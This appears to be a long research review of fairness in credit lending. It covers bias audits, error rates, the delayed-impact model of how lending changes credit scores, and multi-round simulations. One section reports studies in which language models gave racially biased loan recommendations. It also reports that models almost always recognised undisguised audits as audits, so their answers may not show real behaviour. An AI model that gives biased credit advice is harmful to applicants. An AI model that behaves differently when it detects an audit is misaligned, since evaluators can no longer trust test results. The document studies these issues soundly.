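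This is the strongest available evidence about a system a lender actually used, though it covers one company and only the loans it made. If the platform had turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the rest correctly, the test would not have detected it. The researchers also had to estimate race from names and addresses, which may hide part of the difference. Bhutta and colleagues doubt that outcome tests would work as well for mortgages. Researchers usually have data on defaults but not profits, and the two can diverge when the government covers the losses or when some groups repay early more often than others.

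The result does not hold for every lender. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2021 study by Dobbie and others found bias against immigrants and older people in UK lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) matched approved US mortgages to Freddie Mac's records. They found no significant racial difference in delinquency and, after controlling for credit risk, no difference in interest rates.

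### Error rates on consumer loans

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* trained a default-prediction model on 1,344,936 finished Lending Club loans, made between 2007 and 2018, and compared its predictions with actual outcomes by borrower income. The model flagged 72.8% of defaulters earning under $50,000 but only 56.0% of those earning over $100,000. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, its false positive rate, meaning the share of defaulters it approved, would be about 27% for the low earners and 44% for the high earners. The model was nonetheless about equally well calibrated for each income group.

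Taking income out of the model reduced the gap from 16.9 percentage points to 7.5. Much of the rest came from the interest rate, because Lending Club had charged high earners less and the model predicted lower risk for loans with low rates. Removing both variables reduced the gap to 3.6 points, or 2.6 on loans held back for testing. Most of the remaining gap came from loan size and home ownership, which are related to income.

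This shows how a lender's earlier judgement can pass into a new model through a variable that looks harmless. However, the paper does not audit Lending Club's own system, and the data do not include race or how refused applicants would have fared. The paper also does not give the corresponding rates for borrowers who repaid, so it is unclear whether the model would wrongly refuse low earners more often.

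### Language models as loan officers

With a language model, researchers can test the effect of changing only an applicant's race, which real lending rarely allows. Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, combining three invented credit scores with two races. For each of the 6,000 resulting applications, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

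The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files, and it recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points had about the same effect on approval. For applicants with weak scores, the gaps widened to 13.3 points and 47 basis points. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns, and gaps remained when the file indicated race only indirectly, through a name or a city.

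The researchers then added a short instruction to "use no bias", which eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in rates from 35 to 14 basis points. The instruction is easy to add, but they tested it on the same kind of file, with race stated openly, so a lender could not assume that it would work as well on subtler cues.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that when the request gave only a bare description of the loan, three of five models produced a racial gap in interest rates at least as large as the 13.1 basis points an earlier study had found before controls. A fuller description generally narrowed the gaps.

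Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The method could find bias, since it detected artificial disparities that the researchers had planted. But the models nearly always identified an undisguised audit as an audit, so their answers may not show how they would treat a real applicant. Candidate order had as large an effect as any demographic difference.

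The difference between these findings and Bowen's could come from the models or from the use of names rather than an explicit label. Either way, an older 8.5-point result is a poor estimate of what a current model would do.

Bias may be easier to find in the clerical work around a loan than in the lending decision itself. *MortarBench* (2026) added transfers from named people to applicants' bank statements, then tested agents that process mortgage paperwork. Seven models labelled transfers from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases, and the rate for other names was on average 58 percentage points higher. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in the Latin alphabet narrowed the gap somewhat, and a purpose-built agent cut the average gap to 33 points. A wrong label could lead to more questions and delays for an applicant whom the lender eventually approves.

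All of these experiments test models that anyone can use, or agents built on them. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to leave underwriting to an off-the-shelf model. They chose the task partly because its strict rules might have constrained the models. The systems that banks and fintechs are known to use for these decisions are mostly specialised models that never receive the applicant's race. The risk with these systems is that a model that ignores race can still be wrong about one group, as Coots and colleagues found.

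### When approval, price and error rates disagree

Mortgage studies consistently find that Black and Hispanic applicants are refused more often, that differences in recorded risk explain much of this, and that price gaps among approved borrowers are small. They differ on how much of the remaining approval gap is discrimination. The personal-loan data suggest the opposite on price, partly because researchers asked different questions. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether borrowers with the same score paid the same price, while Coots and colleagues asked about borrowers with the same true risk, which a score can misstate.

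Credit scores look biased in opposite directions depending on the test. By the calibration test, they understate the difference in risk between Black and white people, as in Bakker and colleagues' figures for a score of 650. VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, had reported no such bias, but Bakker and colleagues traced the discrepancy mainly to the company's use of zip codes to infer race. The other test compares only people with spotless repayment records both before and after the date of the score. Among them, Black consumers at age 25 score on average more than 30 points lower than white consumers, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, which describes the same research. The gap shrinks by more than half by middle age.

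Correcting one of these errors can make the other worse. Coots and colleagues estimated that adding race and sex to the risk model would lower approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raise approvals in the other racial groups by about 1 point. Prices would then match risk more closely. But most borrowers near a lender's threshold repay, so the change would probably lower the true positive rate for Black applicants and raise it for everyone else.

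## How does one round of lending change applicants' credit scores?

The criteria described so far apply to a lender's decisions when it makes them, not to their later effects on borrowers. Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it, and the next lender sees the result. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) found that a disadvantaged group's average score can rise, stay the same or fall when a lender adopts either demographic parity or equal opportunity. The outcome depends on the lender's costs, the spread of scores and the relative size of the groups.

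### A model of one round

The model has one lender, two groups and one round of loans. In the version for credit scores, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and a borrower who defaults loses 150. An applicant whom the lender refuses keeps the same score. Someone who would repay with probability p can therefore expect a loan to change their score by

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150.

This is zero when p is two-thirds. Borrowers thus have a break-even point too, and it is lower than the lender's 0.8.

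For the average over a whole group, let π(x) be the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the share of those people whom the lender approves, and Δ(x) the expected change in score for those who get a loan. Then

mean change = the sum, over all scores x, of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x).

Refused applicants add nothing to the sum but still count toward the group's size, so a few very safe loans raise the average only a little. The table shows the results for group A in the two-group example when the lender lends to the safest band first and works down.

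| Score band | Repayment probability | Expected change per borrower | A's approval rate, down to this band | A's mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.95 | +63.75 | 10% | +6.4 |
| Second | 0.85 | +41.25 | 30% | +14.6 |
| Third | 0.70 | +7.5 | 60% | +16.9 |
| Bottom | 0.40 | −60 | 100% | −7.1 |

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot a group's mean change in credit score against its approval rate and call this the outcome curve. Group A's curve starts at zero, climbs steeply to 14.6 points at 30% approval and then more gently to a peak of 16.9 at 60%. It then falls to 10.9 at 70% and to zero near 88%. The slope of an outcome curve never increases, because each new borrower is at least as risky as the one before.

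Active harm means that the group's average score falls, which happens in A when the lender approves more than about 88% of the group. Relative harm means that the average gains less than it would under profit-maximising lending. The profit-maximising lender approves 30% of A, which raises the average by 14.6, and approving about 64% produces the same gain. Approval rates between 30% and about 64% raise A's average by more than that, while rates outside this range cause relative harm.

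B's curve, by contrast, peaks at 39.4 points when the lender approves 90% and is still at 33.4 when the lender approves everyone, so no approval rate can cause active harm to B.

A group's average score can rise even though some of its members lose many points. At 30% approval, 265 people in A gain 75 points and 35 lose 150. At 60%, 475 gain and 125 lose. The 60% rate gives A its highest average, 2.3 points above the average at 30%, but it also leads to 90 more defaults. Someone who thinks a default does more harm than the scoring formula implies could reasonably prefer the lower rate. Liu and colleagues leave the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals to future work.

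### Why profit-seeking alone does no active harm

In this model, a profit-maximising lender never causes active harm as long as a default is relatively worse for the lender than for the borrower. In the example, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, while a default lowers the borrower's score by twice as much as repayment raises it. The lender therefore approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, all of whom can expect to gain points. Liu and colleagues consider the condition realistic for bank loans.

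If such a lender errs, it lends too little. It refuses people in the third band, who have a 70% chance of repaying and would gain 7.5 points on average. A fairness criterion can help A by getting some of them approved, but it may go too far and also get people approved in the bottom band, where the average borrower loses 60 points.

The condition depends on the size of the score changes. If repayment added only 30 points, the borrower's break-even point would be 83%, and people with an 81% chance of repaying would get loans that lowered their scores on average.

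### How far each criterion moves group A

Under demographic parity, the lender picks the common approval rate that earns it the most. Liu and colleagues proved that it should keep raising the rate as long as

(A's share of applicants × profit on the next loan in A) + (B's share × profit on the next loan in B)

is positive. Between 60% and 70% approval, the next loan in A is in the bottom band and loses 20, while the next loan in B earns 2.5. If A makes up a share g of all applicants, going on is worthwhile when 2.5 × (1 − g) is more than 20 × g, or when g is below one-ninth. The lender then approves 70% of both groups. Beyond 70%, it loses money on both and stops. If the groups are the same size, it stops at 40%, as in the earlier comparison of the criteria.

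Equal opportunity works similarly, but the lender weighs profit per percentage point of true positive rate instead of profit per loan. Without either criterion, the lender approves 30% of A for a gain of 14.6, regardless of A's share.

| A's share of applicants | Demographic parity: approval rate and mean change in A | Equal opportunity: approval rate and mean change in A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70%, +10.9 | 65%, +13.9 |
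| 10% | 70%, +10.9 | 60%, +16.9 |
| 20% | 60%, +16.9 | 60%, +16.9 |
| 50% | 40%, +15.4 | 34%, +15.0 |

Neither criterion is better for A in every row. When A is a tenth of applicants, demographic parity does relative harm, while equal opportunity takes A to the peak of its curve. When the groups are the same size, demographic parity is slightly better for A. The smaller A is, the more generously the lender lends to it, because a few bad loans in A cost less than giving up many good ones in B. A small minority therefore faces the greatest risk of too much lending.

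Demographic parity cannot cause active harm to A here, because the lender would never approve more than 70% of B. But if 900 of B's 1,000 applicants were in the top two bands and A made up less than one-ninth of all applicants, demographic parity would raise A's approval rate to 90% and lower its average score by 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues proved that if lending to A at B's profit-maximising rate would lower A's average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A's share of applicants is small enough. A similar result holds for equal opportunity.

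They also found a class of cases in which equal opportunity is the safer choice. Suppose the two groups' scores have the same spread but different averages, repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above group A's average would raise that average. Then, for a range of group A sizes, demographic parity lowers the group's scores while equal opportunity raises them. Outside these cases the reverse can happen, so neither criterion is safer in general.

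A lender can also adopt a criterion in part, by accepting a penalty for each point of difference between the groups. As the penalty grows, the results move from profit-maximising lending towards the full criterion. A moderate penalty can be better for A than either extreme. If A is 5% of applicants, a moderate penalty on the gap in approval rates leads the lender to approve 60% of A, the peak of A's curve, while full demographic parity raises the approval rate to 70%.

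### How equal opportunity can reduce lending

If a profit-maximising lender approves a smaller share of A, the disadvantaged group, than of B, imposing demographic parity never lowers A's approval rate. Imposing equal opportunity can lower it when A is sharply divided between very safe and very risky people.

Suppose two other groups, C and D, have 1,000 applicants each. In C, 800 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 200 have a 10% chance. In D, 900 have a 95% chance and 100 have a 70% chance. The lender approves only applicants with a 95% chance, so its approval rates are 80% in C and 90% in D. Yet the true positive rate is higher in C, at 97.4% against 92.4%, because only about 10% of the people refused in C would have repaid, compared with about 70% in D.

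The lender can equalise the two rates most cheaply by turning away about 41 safe applicants in C. C's approval rate then falls to 76%, and its average gain falls from 51.0 points to 48.4. This counts as an improvement under a measure of fairness to creditworthy people, even though C was already getting fewer loans.

### If the lender underestimates a group

Scores that are too low for one group strengthen the case for fairness criteria. Liu and colleagues proved that a lender that underestimates group A's scores approves too few of its members, whether it maximises profit or follows demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors also make A's true positive rate look too low. Because underestimation makes profit maximisation worse for A, a wider range of approval rates would be an improvement.

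Suppose the lender underestimates everyone in A by 0.10. It then approves only the top band, and A gains 6.4 points instead of 14.6. Any approval rate from 10% to about 78% would now give A a larger gain than the lender's choice, compared with 30% to 64% when the lender's estimates were accurate. If the groups are the same size, demographic parity leads this lender to approve 30% of each. In A, these are the people an accurate lender would have approved, so the criterion cancels out the mistake. But B's approval rate drops from 70% to 30%.

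If the lender instead overestimates how likely a group is to repay, it already lends too much to that group, so a fairness criterion has less room to help. This case may be more relevant to some US lenders, since Coots and colleagues concluded that a fintech platform had probably underestimated how often Black borrowers would default.

### The simulation with real scores

Liu and colleagues used the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues to see which of these outcomes is likely in practice. They kept only Black and white people and set their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. They also let the repayment rate at a given score differ by race, as it does in the data. Repayment again added 75 points to a borrower's score, and default removed 150.

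The results depended on how much a default cost the lender relative to what a repaid loan earned. At a ratio of four to one, demographic parity caused active harm by lowering the average score of Black borrowers, but at ten to one it did not. Equal opportunity and profit-maximising lending caused no active harm at either ratio. At four to one, they changed Black borrowers' average score by similar amounts, and equal opportunity came much closer than demographic parity to the best approval rate.

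Demographic parity does less damage when defaults cost the lender more, because a stricter lender approves fewer white applicants and Black applicants' approval rate does not have to rise as far to match. The two-group example shows the same effect. At a ratio of ten, the lender breaks even at a 91% chance of repayment and approves only the top band in each group, for a gain of 6.4 points in A. If A is a tenth of applicants, demographic parity raises its approval rate to 40% and its gain to 15.4 points, whereas at a ratio of four it lowered A's gain.

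Both ratios are plausible because they match the earlier break-even points for loans at 25% and 10% interest. A regulator that required demographic parity from all lenders could therefore help borrowers at some lenders and hurt them at others.

### Maximising the group's gain directly

A lender that wants to improve a group's scores could pursue that aim directly. Liu and colleagues propose that the lender decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. The lender approves applicants from the highest score down until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or its limit on lost profit.

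In the example, each extra loan in A's third band costs the lender 5. A budget of 500 pays for 100 more loans, which raises A's approval rate to 40% and its gain to 15.4 points. This is the cheaper alternative to demographic parity described earlier, with the same loans made in A and none withdrawn from B. A budget of 1,500 pays for the whole third band and brings A's gain to its peak. A larger budget has no further effect, since lending to the bottom band would lower A's average.

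This clearly improves on demographic parity by the measure Liu and colleagues chose. However, it does not require the groups to be treated equally by any of the other measures, and it still uses different thresholds for different groups, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may face legal challenges.

It also depends heavily on the forecast of how scores will change. Suppose repayment adds 50 points instead of 75. Borrowers in the third band then lose 10 points on average. A lender that expects 75 and has enough money will still approve 60% of A, for a gain of 5.0 points. A would have gained 8.0 points if the lender had maximised profit.

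### How much does a default lower a score?

The figures of 75 and 150 are assumptions, but the penalty can be compared with real data. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, measured how far scores fell when a student loan first appeared as 90 days overdue between 2016 and 2019. The average drop was 87 points for people who started below 620, 143 for those between 620 and 659, 165 between 660 and 759, and 171 at 760 or above. A later post, *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), found a similar pattern in early 2025, with drops of 74, 140 and 177 points for people with low, middle and high scores.

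A penalty of 150 is thus about right in the middle of the range but far too large at the bottom. This matters because the people whom demographic parity adds tend to have low scores. Suppose A's lower two bands have scores below 620, its second band is between 620 and 659, and its top band is just above that. With the penalties from 2016 to 2019, A's average change is then:

| A's approval rate | With a penalty of 150 for everyone | With penalties that depend on the score |
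|---|---|---|
| 30% | +14.6 | +14.8 |
| 60% | +16.9 | +22.7 |
| 70% | +10.9 | +20.5 |
| 100% | −7.1 | +13.8 |

No approval rate now causes active harm, and a 70% rate, which previously caused relative harm, now produces an improvement of nearly 6 points. The New York Fed's figures are for student loans and a different credit score, so they cannot directly replace the ones in the simulation. But they suggest that the active harm from demographic parity comes partly from the flat penalty.

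Default can still harm people with low scores, who have fewer points left to lose but still owe the debt. The later post notes that new delinquencies were unlikely to affect credit access much for people with scores below 620, since lenders would probably have refused most of them new credit anyway. It also describes collection efforts that included taking money from wages and Social Security payments, a loss that credit scores don't measure.

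The 75-point reward is harder to check. One randomised study, *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, found that a loan designed to build credit had no average effect on scores. It lowered scores for people who already had loans and raised them for people who didn't.

A credit bureau can also change the scoring formula. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) extended Liu and colleagues' model to include a bureau that alters the scores lenders see. The lender's profit was more sensitive to these changes under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because demographic parity led the lender to make more loans to people with boosted scores who were unlikely to repay.

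### Is a refusal harmless?

In the model, a refusal does not change an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues concede that a refused application can lower it, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. According to myFICO, the consumer website for FICO scores, one additional credit inquiry takes less than five points off most people's scores. Approved applicants also go through an inquiry, so the first inquiry hardly affects the comparison between approved and refused applicants.

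What people do after a refusal may matter more. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a way to simulate such feedback, points out that refused applicants may apply elsewhere and collect several inquiries. In the example, if each refusal lowers an applicant's score by just over 9 points, or about two further inquiries, A's average score ends up higher at 70% approval than at 30%, and demographic parity no longer causes relative harm. If a refusal lowers the score by more than about 21 points, even profit-maximising lending reduces A's average score, because it refuses 70% of the group.

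Liu and colleagues show how to extend the model so that a refusal lowers the applicant's score. Their results still hold only if profit-maximising lending does not lower the disadvantaged group's average score and the advantage of a loan over a refusal grows with the score. If a refusal lowers the score by more than 21 points, the example no longer meets both conditions.

Refusal can also harm applicants in ways that their credit scores don't show. In a study of business loans, Fringuellotti found that approval raised applicants' incomes five years later by more than 10% compared with those of refused applicants. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes a South African trial that offered loans to applicants whom lenders had narrowly rejected. J-PAL reports that having a credit score made later approval 19% more likely but had no effect on the score itself. A model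 that measures only changes in credit scores would leave out both benefits and so understate the harm of refusal.

### When a risky loan pays off for the lender

If scores change, a borrower who repays may be a better customer next time. A loan below the lender's break-even point, which we have so far counted as a loss, may then be profitable overall. Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, at which the lender expects to break even, and repayment would raise this chance to 85%. A second loan would then earn 2.5 on average. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore carries an expected later profit of 0.8 × 2.5, or 2, so the lender could lend slightly below its usual threshold without expecting a loss overall.

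Valdrighi and colleagues worked out when this happens and tested it on the 2003 scores, with Black people making up 12% of the population. In the test, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. A default also lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, while a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50. They looked for the fairness policy that gave the lender its best result on the next round of applications. When repayment added 37.5, 75 or 150 points, that policy lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 620, 580 or 550, respectively, and kept the threshold for white applicants unchanged.

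These figures overstate the case for lower thresholds because they compare only the lender's second-round results and leave out its first-round losses on loans below its break-even point. Those losses are tiny for a small change in the threshold, but may not be for a cut of 75 or 100 points. The lender also benefits only if the borrower comes back, and a borrower whose score has just improved could go to another lender.

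The benefit disappeared when the lender narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants. In one test, the score threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. Another drawback of levelling down is that the lender loses good customers in the larger group.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show how a lender can appear to improve while its applicants become worse off. In an extreme case where scores could fall after a default but never rise, lending to more Black applicants reduced their average chance of repaying. This didn't increase the lender's profit, but it did increase its accuracy, because people who had defaulted now had such low scores that the lender could correctly refuse them. Equal opportunity has a similar weakness over time, because it doesn't count refused applicants who would default. If refusals damage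 people's finances so much that fewer of them would repay, the true positive rate goes up.

### Why only one round?

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for stopping after a single round. The designer of a lending system usually knows when someone will evaluate and perhaps replace it, so that is a natural time to measure its effects. Over longer periods, changes in the wider economy could matter more than the lender's decisions.

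The result still depends on when scores are measured. The New York Fed measured them in the quarter after a delinquency appeared. The record stays on a borrower's credit report for seven years, but scores tend to recover as it ages. A single early measurement may therefore overstate the lasting loss from a default and miss any later loans that a borrower who repays can get. In a simulation in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity at first caused active harm to the advantaged group, but over repeated rounds both groups ended up better off than they had started.

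## Do these effects last over many rounds, and do real borrowers show them?

After one round of lending, borrowers come back with new scores, the lender retrains its model on the people it approved, and some refused applicants stop applying. Any of these changes can strengthen or undo the effects of the first round. Most of the research uses simulations, which reach different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about how people respond to a loan or a refusal. Experiments with real borrowers can test some of those assumptions.

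### Three rounds instead of one

Suppose borrowers in the two-group example move up one score band when they repay and down one when they default, and their real chance of repaying changes to match their new band. Borrowers in the top band who repay stay there. Refused applicants keep their scores, and everyone applies again in the next round. One lender approves the top two bands in both groups every round. A second lender does the same but also approves group A's third band in the first round only.

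| | Third band always refused | Third band approved in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from A, round 1 | 1,250 | −250 |
| Profit from A, round 2 | 2,000 | 2,525 |
| Profit from A, round 3 | 1,953 | 3,292 |
| Gap in base rates before round 2 | 18.5 points | 18.0 points |
| Gap in base rates before round 3 | 18.4 points | 16.6 points |

The generous lender gives up 1,500 in the first round but is 364 ahead by the end of the third, because 210 of the 300 extra borrowers repay and become profitable customers. The other 90 default and drop to the bottom band, where neither lender will approve them again. The gap in base rates, initially 18 points, narrows under the generous lender but widens slightly under the stricter one, because there more people in B get loans and so more of them improve.

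These results hold only if repaying a loan makes people safer borrowers. If repaying raised their scores but left their real chance of repaying the next loan at 70%, the lender would lose another 1,050 on those 210 people in the second round instead of earning 525.

### Equal opportunity over many rounds

*Fairness is not static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) extends Liu and colleagues' one-round model to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the simulation. A lender that followed equal opportunity made many more loans to the lower-scoring group than a profit-maximising lender did, but some of those loans were too risky, so the group's average credit score fell further behind. Srinivasan notes that whether the group is better off depends on whether one counts loans or credit scores.

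The simulation also showed that true positive rates can be equal in every round but unequal overall. Suppose a lender approves 40% of repayers in both groups in the first year and 80% in the second. If 600 repayers from A apply in the first year and 300 in the second, while 300 from B apply in the first year and 600 in the second, the lender approves 53% of A's repayers over the two years and 67% of B's. An auditor who checks each year separately would miss this gap.

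*Systemic Fairness* (2023) found a more hopeful pattern in another simulation of repeated lending, where the gap in true positive rates shrank steadily. Repayment raised borrowers' scores and default lowered them, so good and bad risks became easier to tell apart. But the gap can shrink in this way even if many people are getting worse off.

### Retraining on the borrowers the lender chose

A lender that updates its model every year learns only from the people it approved. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows in a formal model that if a lender never approves anyone below its current threshold, it can end up setting the threshold too high and approving too few people from minority groups.

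The earlier lender underestimates everyone in A by 0.10 and so refuses the second band. If it corrects its model one band at a time, it never learns that 85% of that band would repay. It could find out by approving 50 applicants from that band, and it should expect to earn 125 by doing so, because these loans are profitable. The same test in the bottom band would cost about 1,000. A lender that wants to explore therefore has good reason to start just below its threshold.

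A fairness target does not help if the lender measures fairness only among its borrowers. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender that saw repayment only for approved applicants. Learning methods designed to be fair behaved like one with no fairness target and left the gap among all applicants in place. A method that also estimated the missing outcomes was as fair as one given every applicant's outcome, and it earned more.

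### When applicants stop applying

Most long-term models assume that people keep applying no matter how the lender treats them. Dankloff et al., in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, object that applicants may give up on lenders they see as unfair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls this a sampling feedback loop, because a group the lender often refuses can become a smaller share of the applicants the lender learns from.

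Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, model it with a simple equation:

next round's applicants = this round's applicants × share who return + newcomers.

Suppose 90% of approved applicants return, 60% of refused ones do, and each group gains 200 newcomers per round. If the lender approves the profit-maximising 30% of applicants in A and 70% in B, 69% of A's applicants and 81% of B's return. If these approval rates stay the same, A shrinks from 1,000 applicants to about 645, while B grows to about 1,053. Demographic parity, with 40% of each group approved, would bring both groups to about 714.

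The paper's main theorem shows that if groups get better decisions as their share of applicants grows, and worse ones as it shrinks, then a group whose share starts to fall will keep shrinking and may almost disappear. This can happen even when the lender satisfies a fairness criterion in every round. The remedy is to choose a criterion that equalises whatever makes people stay. If refusals drive people away, that would mean equalising approval rates.

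The theorem's condition does not always hold in lending. In the one-round model, a lender that followed equal opportunity approved more of A when A was a small share of applicants. If people leave because they are refused, A's decline would then slow or stop.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed simulation of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, starting from real differences in wealth. Borrowers become richer when they repay loans, and people apply more often when their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals. The lender uses a learning method that takes these responses into account.

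| Lender's aim | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The equal-opportunity criterion made little difference because the lender soon met it among the people who applied, and from then on behaved almost as if it cared only about profit. Men started out wealthier, applied more often and ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked early, at about 5–7%, and then fell to 1.8%. A penalty on the wealth gap remained effective because the gap tended to reopen, but the penalty cut the lender's profit by a third.

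The assumptions favour wide lending, since borrowers in this simulation lose nothing when they default. Palit and colleagues also chose the strength of the response to approvals rather than estimating it from real applicants. Another version of equal opportunity, which aimed to raise the lower of the two true positive rates, reduced the average wealth gap to 208, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 1,329, so that average is not a reliable guide to what any one lender would see.

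### Does approval make people more creditworthy?

If a lender approves more people, some may use the money to train for a better job, and others may feel less need to keep their finances in order. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) call these the "leg-up" and "lack of motivation" effects in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* They show that the long-run result of a fairness criterion can depend on which effect is stronger.

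Their model follows the share of a group that would repay. This share settles where the number of people who become creditworthy in each round equals the number who stop being so. If g is the chance that an uncreditworthy person becomes creditworthy and k is the chance that a creditworthy person stays that way, the long-run share is

g / (g + 1 − k).

The chances of staying creditworthy and of becoming creditworthy both depend on how many people the lender approves. In a hypothetical example of the leg-up effect, a creditworthy person stays creditworthy with probability 0.95 after an approval and 0.80 after a refusal. An uncreditworthy person becomes creditworthy with probability 0.20 after an approval and 0.10 after a refusal. In the same example for the lack-of-motivation effect, the figures for approval and refusal are swapped.

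| | Approves 50% of repayers, 10% of defaulters | Approves 80% of repayers, 30% of defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 47% creditworthy in the long run | 62% |
| Lack of motivation | 60% | 50% |

The more generous lender does a lot of good in one case and a lot of harm in the other. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for two groups that respond differently to decisions but whose scores are equally informative. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap, or at least do not widen it, if the leg-up effect dominates. If lack of motivation dominates, neither narrows it and both can make it worse. In either case the disadvantaged group never overtakes the other. (These results require the system to have a single equilibrium.)

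The groups may instead respond in the same way, but with uncreditworthy people in one group tending to have lower scores. In that case, if there is a leg-up effect and a repaid loan earns enough relative to the loss on a default, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity may narrow it or reverse which group is behind. If the groups would have become equal without any criterion, imposing one can create a gap.

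Under Liu and colleagues' scoring rule, a loan helps people who would repay and hurts those who would default, so the rule fits neither pure case. Zhang and colleagues warn that in such mixed cases a slight change in the scores or in people's responses can reverse the conclusion. This may explain why D'Amour and colleagues found a widening gap while other simulations found the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the 2003 credit scores for Black and white people, assuming a leg-up effect. Demographic parity generally brought the groups' repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. Equal opportunity widened the gap in some settings where creditworthy people were unlikely to stay creditworthy after being refused a loan.

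Sometimes no choice of thresholds can make the groups equal. With the leg-up figures above, refusing everyone brings one group's creditworthy share to 33%, and approving everyone brings it to 80%. If the other group's share could never fall below 85%, the lender could make the groups equal only by changing how people respond to its decisions, for example by offering financial training to borrowers or support to people it refuses. In the model, anything that makes people more likely to become or stay creditworthy raises their group's long-run share.

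### Can a lender remove the conflict between criteria?

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they predict. Such changes could ease the conflict between fairness criteria, which mostly disappears if base rates are equal between groups. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, argue that a decision-maker can sometimes make base rates equal, and could then satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and equal reliability of decisions at the same time.

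Their models describe hiring, where workers decide how much to invest in their skills after seeing what an employer rewards. In the simplest version, the employer sees one test result and sets one threshold per group. If one group starts with weaker skills or finds training more expensive, the employer must give that group extra encouragement to close the gap. But equal error rates require the same threshold for both groups, which prevents the employer from giving that encouragement.

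The conflict can disappear when workers have many skills, some improvable and some fixed. The employer can use the weight it gives improvable skills to encourage training, then adjust the weight it gives fixed skills to equalise the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues proved that many policies can achieve both goals if there are enough skills of each kind.

A lender could in principle do something similar. It might give more weight to recent bill payments, which people can change, and use the length of their credit history, which they cannot, to adjust the error rates. But the employer in this model knows how workers will respond and can use different weights for each group. Regulation B forbids a US lender to use race or sex in its score. The guarantee also covers only the final state. The conflict need not be permanent, but applicants might face unequal treatment for years before it ends,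 and the result doesn't show that lenders know how to end it.

### When a fairer policy wins after deployment

A lender usually compares policies on past data, where more fairness means less profit. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), Valdrighi and colleagues ask when this comparison is misleading. They start with policies that offer the best available trade-offs on past data, so none beats another on both profit and fairness. Each policy then changes the applicants' scores, and the researchers compare the policies again using the changed scores. A fairer policy now beats a less fair one if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

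For the lender, this happens when

gain from having better applicants ≥ extra cost on past data.

The fairer policy must also remain fairer. Near the break-even point, lowering the threshold slightly costs the lender almost nothing, so the lender recovers the cost in the next round if approval makes applicants near that point more valuable customers than refusal would.

This is clearest under what the paper calls Rawlsian fairness, which aims to improve the position of the worst-off group and never reduces any group's approval rate. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that if marginal borrowers improve in this way, a policy that gives fairness no weight, or too little, always does worse than some fairer policy.

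Egalitarian fairness aims to equalise the groups, which can mean refusing people in the better-off group. The lender then comes out ahead only if it gains more from the worse-off group than it loses from the other. In the three-round example, suppose the lender follows the cheapest version of equal opportunity for one round and then goes back to maximising profit. The roughly 44 extra borrowers in A add only about 77 to its second-round profit. Refusing B's second band costs it 750 immediately and another 1,162 in the second round, because those people missed the chance to move up. Equalising can also go too far and leave the originally worse-off group ahead.

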